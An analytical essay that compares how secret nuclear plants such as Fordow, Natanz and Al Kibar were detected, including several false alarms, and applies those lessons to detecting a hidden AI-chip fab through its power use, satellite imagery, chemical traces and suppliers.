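Both inferences were reasonable, but inspectors could not locate a site from either one. A missing step in the fuel cycle is a reason to search, but the state may have planned to get the material from a site inspectors already knew about. The archive later showed that this was the original plan for Fordow.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few whole weapons programmes remain secret. First, states often want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, which require others to know about them. Of the ten states that acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. Second, new leaders reveal old secrets, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Syria's new government did the same in 2026. These are good reasons to doubt that an unknown nuclear-armed state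 exists, but they are much weaker for individual plants. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and kept Kangson out of public view for another 12 years.

### The plant that Iran announced in June 2025

The table omits the enrichment plant at Isfahan because almost every date is missing. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's Board found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, before inspectors could make their planned visit.

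Inspectors have learned very little since. In December 2025 Grossi said, "We are only allowed to access sites that were not hit", and named Isfahan as one of three damaged sites that inspectors needed to revisit (Iran International, *Satellite images show activity at damaged Iranian nuclear site*, 2025). In November 2026 the agency still did not know the new plant's exact location.

Foreign intelligence services may have known more than the inspectors, but no public evidence shows that any of them had found the plant before Iran announced it. Inspectors at least knew from the declaration that there was something to look for, which they did not know for most of the sites in the table.

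### Three kinds of false alarm

Evidence similar to what exposed real plants has also pointed to plants that did not exist. In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had detected a huge underground complex in North Korea. Satellites had photographed large-scale digging at Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. Officials feared the complex would hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant, in breach of the nuclear freeze North Korea had accepted in 1994.

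After months of bargaining, an American team visited the site in May 1999 and found a large network of unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department reported that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. The tunnels were also the wrong size and shape for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. A second visit a year later found no significant change.

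North Korea had about nine months' warning and could have removed equipment, but it could not easily have changed the layout of tunnels cut into rock. The visit therefore gave strong evidence against a reactor. It did not establish what the tunnels were for, and the State Department did not rule out that North Korea could later adapt them for reprocessing. The main grounds for suspicion had been digging, secrecy and a hostile government, all of which were also present at Fordow, where the suspicion proved correct.

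Iraq's aluminium tubes were a false alarm from purchasing records. In 2001 the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment of high-strength tubes bound for Iraq, which was trying to buy tens of thousands. The CIA judged they were for centrifuge rotors. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets, because Iraq already made a rocket of the same 81-millimetre diameter from the same alloy. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 included the CIA's view as its main judgement and recorded the dissent.

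Inspectors returned to Iraq that November and could examine the tubes, the rocket factory and the purchasing files. The tubes' walls were more than 3 millimetres thick, several times what a rotor needs. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own postwar search supported his conclusion.

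The inspectors resolved this alarm correctly and in time, but the American government did not accept their answer. A check is useful only if decision-makers are willing to be told they were wrong. The case also shows that, for any suspicious purchase, investigators should ask whether the buyer has another known use for exactly that item. North Korea's tubes were more suspicious by this measure, since nobody identified a rocket or another product that matched them.

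Exile groups have a more mixed record. In 2003 the NCRI, which had named Natanz the year before, drew attention to a site at Lashkar Ab'ad, west of Tehran. Iran later admitted to inspectors that it had tried to enrich uranium with lasers there. The group's later claims deserved much closer checking, which they sometimes got.

In February 2015 the National Council of Resistance of Iran announced that Iran was running a secret underground enrichment facility called Lavizan-3 in the suburbs of Tehran. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy door that supposedly shielded the site against radiation. Jeffrey Lewis, the scholar who had disputed the group's credit for exposing Natanz, and his colleagues traced the photograph to the website of an Iranian company that sold such doors. They also found that the buildings belonged to a firm that produced identity documents. These findings removed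 the main visible evidence and gave the site an ordinary explanation, though they did not prove that nothing lay underneath.

The claim about the "Rainbow" site remains unresolved. In May 2025, while the United States and Iran were negotiating, the NCRI alleged that a large complex in Semnan province, east of Tehran, was posing as a chemical works and that its main purpose was to extract tritium, a form of hydrogen that can make a nuclear warhead more powerful. Nobody outside the group has publicly confirmed this. Ordinary safeguards don't require states to account for tritium, so inspectors would have trouble settling the claim by the methods they used at Natanz. The timing, just as a deal seemed possible, is a reason for caution, but the group's accurate claim about Natanz also served its political aims.

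### Why governments sit on what they know

False alarms give governments one reason to wait before announcing a discovery. The IAEA has come to depend on information from others. After a graph was leaked to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) warned that poorly checked material could seriously damage the agency's credibility. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes risks to both sides when intelligence agencies share information with inspectors, but concludes that verification cannot work without such sharing.

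American officials said they had waited to make their accusation about Fordow until construction made the site's purpose undeniable. Waiting strengthens the accusation but gives the builders more time, so it works best when the government has a source who will notice if the work speeds up.

Protecting that source is another reason for silence. Once a target learns how it was caught, it changes its behaviour, a harm that *Secrets in Global Governance* calls "adaptation costs". A state whose telephone calls appear in a public report will use different telephones, and an agent whose information appears there may die. Carnegie and Carson, who wrote the book, give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles. In an internal memorandum the next year, the CIA complained that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes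 to avoid in the future".

A government can reduce this drawback by telling inspectors privately and leaving out the most revealing details. According to Mark Hibbs, the United States did this with Natanz, giving the IAEA the coordinates and a limited part of its findings. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019), a statistical study, found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected facilities fell. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the agency's legal powers also grew after 1991, so it is hard to separate the results of better secrecy from those of better inspections.

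The remaining reason is political, because publicity can frighten other states into breaking the rules too. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, gives a simple model in which an enforcer discovers that state A is breaking the rules, while state B does not know. The enforcer should reveal the violation if public pressure would make A give up its programme, but does better to keep quiet if A would carry on regardless and B would respond with a programme of its own.

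A test of the model on 13 nuclear programmes used declassified American documents to judge what officials expected each country and its neighbours to do. The United States hid what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan, and Iraq before 1990. In all five, officials thought the programme was irreversible and neighbours might follow. In the other eight, at least one of these conditions was missing, and the United States publicised the programme or shared its information. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, gave the reasoning for secrecy in 1969 when he wrote of Israel that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

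All 13 cases fit the model, which is impressive but should be discounted somewhat because the same researchers judged both what officials expected and how those officials acted. They also concede that Pakistan's case had more than one sufficient explanation. They left out Iran because its case was still open, and Syria because the United States had no information advantage over other states, so the study doesn't test the model directly on Natanz, Fordow or Al Kibar.

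This explanation fits Fordow fairly well, because the United States hoped that exposure would unite other governments against Iran. It fits Al Kibar badly, because the bombing left no programme to reverse and Washington stayed silent so that Syria would not feel forced to retaliate. Governments can keep a discovery secret because they fear a war, even when publicity would not encourage anyone else to build a bomb.

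### How often American estimates were wrong

Studies that score intelligence estimates across many countries provide a broader check on the five cases. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery reviewed American intelligence estimates of 16 suspected weapons programmes, from wartime Germany's to Iraq's in the 1990s. He found that the United States had overestimated nine of them, according to Koch's 2010 magazine article *Weapons grade*. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier paper from the same research, stressed that the errors included both overestimates and underestimates. Montgomery and Adam Mount developed the work into a journal article published in 2014.

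Montgomery blamed many of the errors on policy. American warnings about North Korean enrichment became more ominous in the early 2000s, just as relations worsened, and by 2010 he doubted the claim that North Korea had a developed enrichment programme. Within months, Siegfried Hecker saw a hall there that reportedly held 2,000 centrifuges.

Montgomery may still have been right that the 2002 estimates were too high, since the CIA had expected a working plant by about the middle of the decade and nobody has shown that one existed by then. But his example shows a weakness in any such score, which depends on the researcher's judgement of what a country really had. For secret programmes that judgement can change after publication, and some "overestimates" may be correct estimates of plants that nobody has found.

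*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* uses archival documents to compare American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It finds that the intelligence services tended to inflate the danger only when they expected an arms race, rather than by habit. More information about a country's intentions did not reliably make their assessments more accurate.

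The British record on India shows how hard these estimates are to score. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the prediction was technically correct. But the committee gave no warning of the test, although it had promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one. It had included the caveat that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice.

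These studies measure something different from the lags in the table. A service can be right that a country wants a bomb and not know where the plant is, as the Americans were with North Korea. The studies also cover only two countries, and both had large open nuclear programmes that gave analysts much more evidence than Kangson did.

### A clean record with few tests

Baker finds no known major failure of the IAEA's strongest inspection system, which applies when a state accepts both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The weaker system, without the protocol, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. It also missed weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea.

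Inspectors' better powers probably explain part of the difference, but the stronger system has hardly been tested. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while under the protocol. The nearest case is Iran, which was applying the protocol when inspectors sampled three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them. At least some of those visits followed tips from other governments, and Baker could not establish how long the activities had gone unnoticed.

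A perfect score on one test is weak evidence that a system works, because a system that missed half of all secret plants would still have an even chance of catching the first one. States may have avoided cheating under the protocol because they expected to be caught, which would be a success. It is equally possible that states inclined to cheat declined to sign. Iran, Syria and North Korea did not have the protocol in force, and no record of detections can show which explanation is right.

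The IAEA had not finished evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force in 2021. Showing that a country has no secret plant is slow work, even when the country cooperates, so an unfinished evaluation does not mean that the IAEA suspected the country.

### Centrifuges without foreign suppliers

Purchases gave the first lead in three of the five cases, so a programme that bought nothing abroad would be much harder to notice. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that such programmes are feasible. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government reports, and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. According to MIT News's summary of his findings,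 existing controls would not have stopped past programmes.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it in a space the size of a school cafeteria and power it with one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The size and power are consistent with the National Academies' estimates, which work out to about 1,000 centrifuges, 1,000 square metres and 30 kilowatts for one significant quantity a year.

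If Kemp is right, the table, like any such list, is also more likely to miss a state that developed a simple centrifuge at home, because that state might have left no trail of purchases. Iran and North Korea both copied foreign machines and bought thousands of parts, and the purchases made them visible. Kemp therefore wants governments to do more to address the reasons states seek weapons and to rely less on restricting technology.

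The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins thought the conclusion deserved serious debate, but that one article was unlikely to settle the choice between restricting supply and reducing demand, which had divided American specialists since 1945 (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*). What states could do also differs from what they have done. Iran, Libya and North Korea all went to A. Q. Khan's network, which suggests that they thought foreign designs would save time or reduce the risk of failure. But Montgomery found that foreign help was often poor, and that Libya and Iraq failed despite having plenty of it.

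Kemp's argument is strongest as a warning about future programmes. It does not show that states have already built many home-grown plants in secret. A centrifuge programme that bought nothing abroad would still need people, buildings and uranium.

### Simulating the race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, tried to estimate how new technology might change the odds. They suggest that AI could replace some of the expertise that a secret weapons programme needs, while better sensors and analysis could help detectors. Their model gives each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, and the difference between them determines the chance of detection:

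advantage = concealment score − detection score

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × advantage))

The chance of detection is close to 100 percent when detectors are far ahead, 55 percent when the scores are equal, and never below 10 percent. The concealment score rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, while the detection score rises in steps because governments tend to invest after a crisis. The model assumes that states start secret weapons attempts at a rate of one every 20 years.

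Allison and Herzog ran the model for ten years at three speeds of concealment. In the ordinary case detection gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. With heavy early investment it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and its chance of success also responds more sharply to the difference in scores. The results are expected numbers of undetected attempts in a decade:

| Concealment technology doubles every | Ordinary detection | Heavy early investment | Ordinary, if states exploit weak detection | Heavy investment, if states exploit weak detection |
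|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | Near 0 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

In the last two columns, the rate of attempts rises up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead. Heavy investment nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest case but barely changes it in the fastest, unless the number of attempts also rises. Allison and Herzog conclude that if concealment improves very quickly, governments should focus on controlling the technology and reducing demand for weapons. They also find that when concealment is improving fast, upgrading detection two years earlier helps more than making the upgrade twice as large.

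The two authors say the model is a way to structure the problem, not a forecast. Its numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can measure. At 0.05 attempts a year, a decade contains half an attempt on average, and the 10 percent floor on detection limits the expected number of undetected attempts to 0.45. The fastest scenario is already close to that limit with ordinary detection, at 0.40 undetected attempts, or about four in five.

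To check the assumed rate, Allison and Herzog counted secret programmes uncovered since 1991. They left out two that had begun earlier and got 2 in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. Like the table of five sites, this count includes only programmes that somebody found. If half of all attempts went undetected, the true rate would be twice as high.

The paper also claims that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. Its published equations give a reduction of only about 6 percent, because the worst-case share of attempts that escape detection falls from 90 to 85 percent.

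The starting point is harder to defend. In the model, a 30-point lead gives detectors a better than 99.99 percent chance of success, but Allison and Herzog say they chose the curve to match a target of about 90 percent. That target comes from IAEA standards for detecting the diversion of significant amounts of nuclear material, which is easier than finding an undeclared building. The model also counts an attempt as either detected or not, regardless of how long detection takes. It would count Al Kibar as a success, although Syria had been building for more than five years and had nearly finished the reactor when Israel identified it.

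## Finding a chip factory by its size, power use and appearance

Secret enrichment plants are hard to find partly because they are small and use little power. A leading-edge fab, one that makes the most advanced chips, needs a large site and as much electricity as a small city. Satellites could easily photograph it, but it would be hard to tell apart from the many lawful factories that look much the same.

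### A fab beside three nuclear sites

The first of three fabs that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building in Phoenix, Arizona, is well documented. TSMC applied for a federal subsidy, so the US government had to study the project's environmental effects and publish the results. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) uses a similar TSMC plant in Taiwan to estimate what each fab will consume. The construction workforce figure in the table comes from ENR's *Taiwan Semiconductor Plans to Build Second Fab at Phoenix Site*. Iran and Syria have published no reliable figures for workforce or cost, and dashes mark these and other gaps.

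| | First Arizona fab | Fordow | Natanz halls | Al Kibar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Shares a 457-hectare site with two more fabs | An early drawing shows a tunnel hall of about 0.3 hectares | More than 6 hectares of floor | One building, partly underground |
| Electrical load | About 119 MW | 0.09 to 0.6 MW | 1.5 to 10 MW with all 50,000 centrifuges | – |
| Water | 18 million litres a day | – | – | About 52 million litres a day, mostly returned to the river |
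| Construction workforce | More than 10,000 for two fabs | – | – | – |
| Operating staff | 1,100 to 2,000, from forecasts for all three fabs | – | – | – |
| Cost | About $20 billion | – | – | – |
| Build time | About 3½ years to first production | No centrifuges after 2 to 3 years | About 6 years to partial operation | Nearly complete after 6 years |

The table lists one plot of land and two floor areas, so the sizes are not directly comparable. A single supporting building gives a fairer comparison. According to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025), TSMC is building a water recycling plant on 15 acres, or about 6 hectares. The site is roughly as large as the combined floor area of the two large halls at Natanz, and the plant will serve only the first two fabs.

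A fab needs many supporting facilities because dust and impurities ruin chips. Workers make the chips in a cleanroom, a hall with constantly filtered air, and rinse the wafers in water purified far beyond drinking quality. The Arizona Commerce Authority quotes TSMC as saying that each of its Phoenix fabs will have about twice the cleanroom area of a standard fab. The plans also include a central utility plant, buildings for chemicals and hazardous waste, two plants where suppliers will produce gases in bulk, and solar panels over about 4,000 parking spaces.

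Al Kibar is the only nuclear site in the table that would have used more water than the fab, because its pumps were designed to carry away a reactor's heat. A fab can also reduce its water intake by recycling. Axios reports that the first fab uses about 4.75 million gallons a day and recycles 65 percent of it, which would leave about 6 million litres a day to come from outside. NIST gives almost the same total as the demand on the city's supply, so the two sources disagree about how much water the city provides. TSMC eventually wants to recycle at least 90 percent. A secret fab could do the same and draw little attention at the water company, but satellites could see the large treatment plant it would need.

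The cost is about a thousand times R. Scott Kemp's estimate for a simple centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year. The staffing figures are less certain. NIST's draft gives 3,250 workers for all three fabs, but NIST later expected more than 6,000 manufacturing jobs. The City of Phoenix says TSMC already employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, although some are presumably preparing the later fabs.

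A secret fab could start making chips before anyone identified it. TSMC began building a fab in April 2021 and was producing chips there by late 2024, while Israel took five and a half to six years to identify the reactor at Al Kibar. A fab built as quickly as TSMC's and unrecognised for that long could have been making chips for about two years. A secret builder would probably be slower, because TSMC was copying a working plant and could buy equipment and hire contractors openly. Even so, a long delay in detection would be more damaging with a fab, because Al Kibar had produced nothing when Israel found it.

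### Power and heat

The difference in electrical load is so large that it survives considerable uncertainty about centrifuges. The National Academies allowed 30 watts per machine. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, a paper in the journal *Science & Global Security*, gives about 200 kilowatts for a plant of 1,000 machines, or 200 watts each. The higher estimate may include cooling and other services. Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow:

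3,000 × 30 W = 90 kW

3,000 × 200 W = 600 kW

NIST expects each Arizona fab to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day at full production:

2,850 MWh ÷ 24 hours ≈ 119 MW

The fab therefore draws about 200 times as much power as Fordow on the higher estimate of centrifuge power use, and about 1,300 times as much on the lower one. Even Natanz, with all 50,000 centrifuges running, would need at most a twelfth as much power as the fab.

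Satellites can see the equipment that delivers power on this scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines feeding aluminium smelters and desalination plants. A builder could avoid a conspicuous new line by putting the fab next to a power station. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a way to hide a data centre, and it should work for a fab too.

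Nearly all the electricity leaves the fab as heat. The 119 megawatts are almost five times the heat output planned for Al Kibar and nearly half that of the 250-megawatt reactor that the National Academies considered practically impossible to hide. TSMC's fabs use cooling towers. A secret fab might instead send its heat into water, as Al Kibar was designed to do, but this works only if there is enough water. *Uranium Signatures*, a description of how enrichment plants might be detected, says that infrared sensors could detect a rise of about 0.1 degrees Celsius in a modest-sized river. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 megajoules, so:

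119 MW ÷ (4.2 × 0.1) ≈ 280 cubic metres per second

If the fab released all its heat into a smaller river, it would warm the water by more than that. The heat would be harder to detect in the sea or a large lake.

Building underground would do less to hide a chip factory than it did to hide Fordow, whose halls are about 80 to 90 metres underground, according to ThePrint. Even Fordow has a large support building in the open near its tunnel entrances, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Conversion of Fordow*. An underground chip factory would need much larger connections to the surface for power, water, gases and waste heat, and its builders would have to excavate far more rock.

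### How small a secret fab could be

TSMC builds large fabs because it sells chips to the whole world. A state that wanted enough AI chips to break an agreement might manage with much less. ENR reports that the first two Arizona fabs were expected to produce more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 300,000 each. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each wafer yields 30 working AI processors:

300,000 wafers × 30 = 9 million processors a year

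A fab a tenth of the size would still make 900,000 processors a year. If its power use shrank in proportion, it would draw about 12 megawatts. In practice it would need more, because even a small fab must have a cleanroom and at least one of every essential tool. The processors would also need memory and packaging before anyone could use them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because such a fab is too large and too complex. The argument from complexity is stronger, because size depends on how many chips a violator needs, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computing power required for dangerous AI to fall. They acknowledge that secret fabs would then become feasible, but expect them to remain easier to find than the data centres that would use their chips.

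A load of about 12 megawatts would also be close to the point where one test of satellite detection began to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small and nobody had tried to hide the buildings, so the test is weak evidence of how well a classifier would find a site that a state was concealing. Clymer was also looking for data centres, and a fab using the same power would occupy a larger building.

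### Why a visible fab is hard to single out

The builders of a secret fab could leave it looking like a factory, whereas Al Kibar's builders had to make their reactor look like something else. The fab's builders could even admit that it makes chips and lie only about which kind.

The features that make a fab visible are also common in other industries. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre stands out in electricity records because its load stays nearly constant day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. Fabs have the same pattern, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and that range is probably too low. An analyst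 who found an unexplained load of 100 megawatts would have good reason to look at the site, but could not identify it from the load alone.

Cooling equipment has the same weakness. It helps to identify data centres because they pack a lot of heat into a small building. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips needs about 10 megawatts and can fit into 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of large towers beside such a small building is unusual. A full-size fab is a very large building, so cooling towers would not be surprising there.

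Wasil and colleagues say that remote sensing could detect chip factories by their appearance and heat. But the signs they describe, such as specialised cooling units and the heat of computing hardware, are those of data centres. An analyst could infer from heat and cooling only that a building houses an energy-intensive process, which is true of many factories.

The combination of buildings is a more specific clue. An analyst who saw an ultrapure water plant, bulk gas plants and chemical stores around a large windowless hall could reasonably suspect a fab, because a smelter doesn't need ultrapure water and a data centre doesn't need bulk gas plants or chemical stores. But the site could also be a lawful fab, or a factory for products such as display panels that need similar services. Another such site would not look strange in a country with a growing chip industry. The City of Phoenix counts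 more than 70 semiconductor investments in Arizona since 2020, including factories for equipment, materials and packaging as well as chips.

### One secret fab among 300 similar plants

Even an accurate test produces mostly false leads when what it looks for is rare. The numbers in this example are invented. A country has 300 lawful plants that resemble a fab from outside, and one secret fab. Analysts combine satellite images with electricity data into a test that catches 90 percent of secret fabs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other plants:

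300 lawful plants × 5% = 15 false leads

1 secret fab × 90% = 0.9 true leads, on average

If the test flags the secret fab, investigators have 15 false leads as well as the true one. Each plant on their list has only about a 6 percent chance of being the secret fab, even though the test correctly classifies about 95 percent of lawful plants and 90 percent of secret ones.

Following up even 15 false leads might be hard. The United States needed about nine months to get a team into a single suspected site, at Kumchang-ri. A government that demanded access to 16 factories and found nothing wrong at the first 10 would have trouble getting into the other six.

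A register of declared plants improves the odds by removing lawful ones from the search. Suppose that the owners of 280 of the 300 lawful plants declare them, and inspectors confirm what each one does. Only 20 unexplained lawful plants remain, and the test wrongly flags one of them on average. The table shows this case and two ways in which the register might help less:

| Situation | False leads | True leads, on average | Chance that a flagged plant is the secret fab |
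|---|---|---|---|
| No register | 15 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Register with 280 confirmed lawful plants | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Same register, but a 50% chance that the secret fab is on it under a false description | 1 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Same register, but only a 10% chance that a secret fab exists at all | 1 | 0.09 | 8% |

The false description in the third case does more harm than the last column suggests, because half the time the secret fab is on the list of plants that nobody is looking for any more. Inspectors therefore have to visit declared plants, since a register based only on owners' descriptions could protect an owner who lies.

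The last case is probably closer to reality, since most countries will not have a secret fab. Investigators would have to expect nearly every lead to be false, even with a good register. They would also need to accept a finding that nothing was wrong, which the American government failed to do with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

A second test could help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were completely independent, it would cut the 15 false leads to an average of 0.75 and keep an average of 0.81 true leads, so a plant flagged by both tests would have about an even chance of being the secret fab. But tests of power, heat and cooling are not independent, because a display factory that looks like a fab in one will probably look like a fab in the others.

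If an agreement requires states to declare every fab in a register, investigators could prove a violation by showing only that a building is a fab and isn't on the register, whatever it makes. If the agreement covers only fabs that can make advanced AI chips, they would also have to prove what kind of chips the building produces, which is much harder to do from images. The broader rule would be easier to check, but it would put many ordinary chipmakers under inspection.

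### What images can and cannot settle

Satellite images are good for detecting buildings and dating their construction. Brannan used them to date the work at Fordow to within a year, even though the plant was inside a mountain. A fab is built in the open over several years, and the first two in Phoenix needed more than 10,000 workers. Regular images would show the foundations, the cleanroom building, the power connection and the gas plants as they were built. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes monitoring industrial development to find new advanced fabs.

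It also proposes using images and electricity monitoring to check that a known fab has shut down. This is much easier than searching a country, because analysts already know which building to watch and how it looks when running. If its electricity use drops to almost nothing and the cooling towers stop steaming, the fab is very unlikely to be making many chips.

Images are less reliable for telling whether a finished building has begun production. TSMC completed its second Arizona fab in April 2025, according to Axios, but production was not due to start until 2028 (or 2027, according to the City of Phoenix). For at least two years, satellite images would show a complete fab that was not making chips for sale. Heat and power use would help show when the tools started running, though equipment tests also use electricity.

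The generation of chips a fab makes is even harder to determine. The three Arizona fabs will make different generations, from the 4- and 5-nanometre processes in the first to 2-nanometre or better in the third. (The names no longer describe a measurement, but a smaller number means a more advanced process.) All three follow the design of the same Taiwanese plant, and NIST expects them to use the same amount of electricity, with water demand rising by about 20 percent from each fab to the next. An analyst could not tell from these figures whether a fab was using a newer process or producing more chips. These are forecasts, and real consumption may differ more, but it would still depend on how many wafers the fab was making.

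Estimating output from the size of a building is difficult even for centrifuge plants, which repeat the same machine across the floor. Arms Control Wonk (2013) measured Chinese enrichment plants in satellite images and compared their areas with their estimated capacities. Two plants at Hanzhong each had 18,000 square metres of floor space, but the one with Russian centrifuges had an estimated capacity of 500,000 separative work units a year, twice that of the one with Chinese centrifuges. A chip factory contains many different tools, so its output is even harder to estimate from its floor area.

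Spare capacity is almost invisible from outside. NIST considered a case in which TSMC received no subsidy and equipped the first fab only with tools it had already bought. The fab would run at 50 to 70 percent of planned capacity in the same building. If an owner later filled the empty space with more tools, monitors might notice the extra power use, but they could not tell which chips the tools were making.

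A fab that is already full could break an agreement without using any more power. On the illustrative figure of 30 processors per wafer, switching 5 percent of the first fab's output to forbidden chips would give:

300,000 wafers × 5% × 30 = 450,000 processors a year

A state with lawful advanced fabs might find it easier to divert some of their output than to build another fab in secret, because diversion would not change how the fabs look from above. Preventing this would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the fabs.

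Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make a similar distinction for AI agreements in general. They expect satellite images and other methods that need no cooperation to show the broad shape of a state's investments in computing and power, but not to show in detail what computers are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because such centres may be hard to detect.

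The dispute over Kangson lasted six years because specialists had to rely mainly on the building's exterior. With a suspected fab, they might agree that the building made chips but have no way to determine which generation of chips it made.

### Uranium particles and factory chemicals

Samples settled nuclear questions that images could not, as at Kalaye Electric, because a uranium particle shows how far the uranium was enriched. Gulf News' *Inside Iran’s Fordow nuclear site* describes Fordow as enriching uranium to 60 percent, but reports that uranium enriched to 83.7 percent was found there in 2023. Iran had to explain that result even without other evidence.

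A fab leaves many chemical traces, but few would be incriminating. NIST's assessment lists acids for etching and cleaning wafers, solvents, metals, and gases that deposit elements such as arsenic and tungsten. The wastewater contains fluoride, ammonia and tetramethylammonium hydroxide, a chemical used to develop the patterns on wafers. A sampler who found this mixture downstream could probably rule out a data centre or a paper mill. But lawful fabs and some related factories use the same chemicals. No common fab chemical would be suspicious in itself, the way highly enriched uranium is at an undeclared site.

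Some substances may be more specific to advanced production, such as the tin droplets that EUV lithography tools hit with a laser to make their light. But tin is also in the solder of ordinary electronics. Lawful fabs also use EUV tools to make phone processors, so even a perfect test for detecting these tools could not show that a fab was making forbidden chips.

Modern pollution controls would also leave less to collect outside a fab. TSMC plans to destroy at least 90 percent of its fluorinated greenhouse gases, recycle at least 95 percent of its water once its treatment system is complete, and keep some persistent chemicals in closed storage. It does this to protect the environment and comply with its permits. A secret fab could install the same equipment and give the same reasons, so an observer would have no grounds for calling it concealment.

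The closest equivalent to a uranium particle is a finished chip. Engineers can measure its smallest structures under an electron microscope and judge how advanced the process was, much as a laboratory measures a particle's enrichment. But chips do not settle on nearby surfaces as uranium dust does, so someone has to obtain one from inside the fab, from a shipment or from a computer that uses it. Even then, it may not be possible to tell from the chip which building it came from.

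## Finding a chip factory through its suppliers, staff and communications

Satellite images located most of the known nuclear sites, but informants, purchases and intercepted messages often revealed more about what the buildings were for. A fab has more suppliers and staff than a secret enrichment plant, so these sources ought to be better at exposing it. The published arguments for this view rest mostly on the structure of the chip industry and on the nuclear analogy. China's secret effort to copy the machine that leading-edge fabs depend on most also provides a documented case.

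### What a fab has to buy

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, its tools coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern and clean away the residue. The printing tools are the hardest to replace. Those for the most advanced chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. Each EUV machine costs about $250 million and weighs 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

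An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside it. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of this memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and say TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor.

Nuclear investigators usually had more suppliers to watch than investigators of a secret chip factory would. Many firms make pumps, steel and aluminium tubes, so an analyst had to notice an odd order among thousands of ordinary ones. An order for an EUV machine from an unfamiliar buyer would stand out immediately. ASML, which makes the machines, tracks its sales closely enough that it could tell Reuters no customer in China has ever bought one.

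The purchases continue after the fab opens. An EUV machine's lasers fire 50,000 times a second and its mirrors take months to produce, so its owner will eventually need spare parts and someone who can fit them. A builder who cannot call the supplier has to arrange for both in advance, and it is unclear how long a fab could run on stored parts.

Deliveries of materials leave a steadier trail. A secret fab a tenth the size of TSMC's first one in Arizona would use about 30,000 blank wafers a year, or nearly 600 a week, along with gases and chemicals to process them. By comparison, a centrifuge plant that is running well needs few deliveries.

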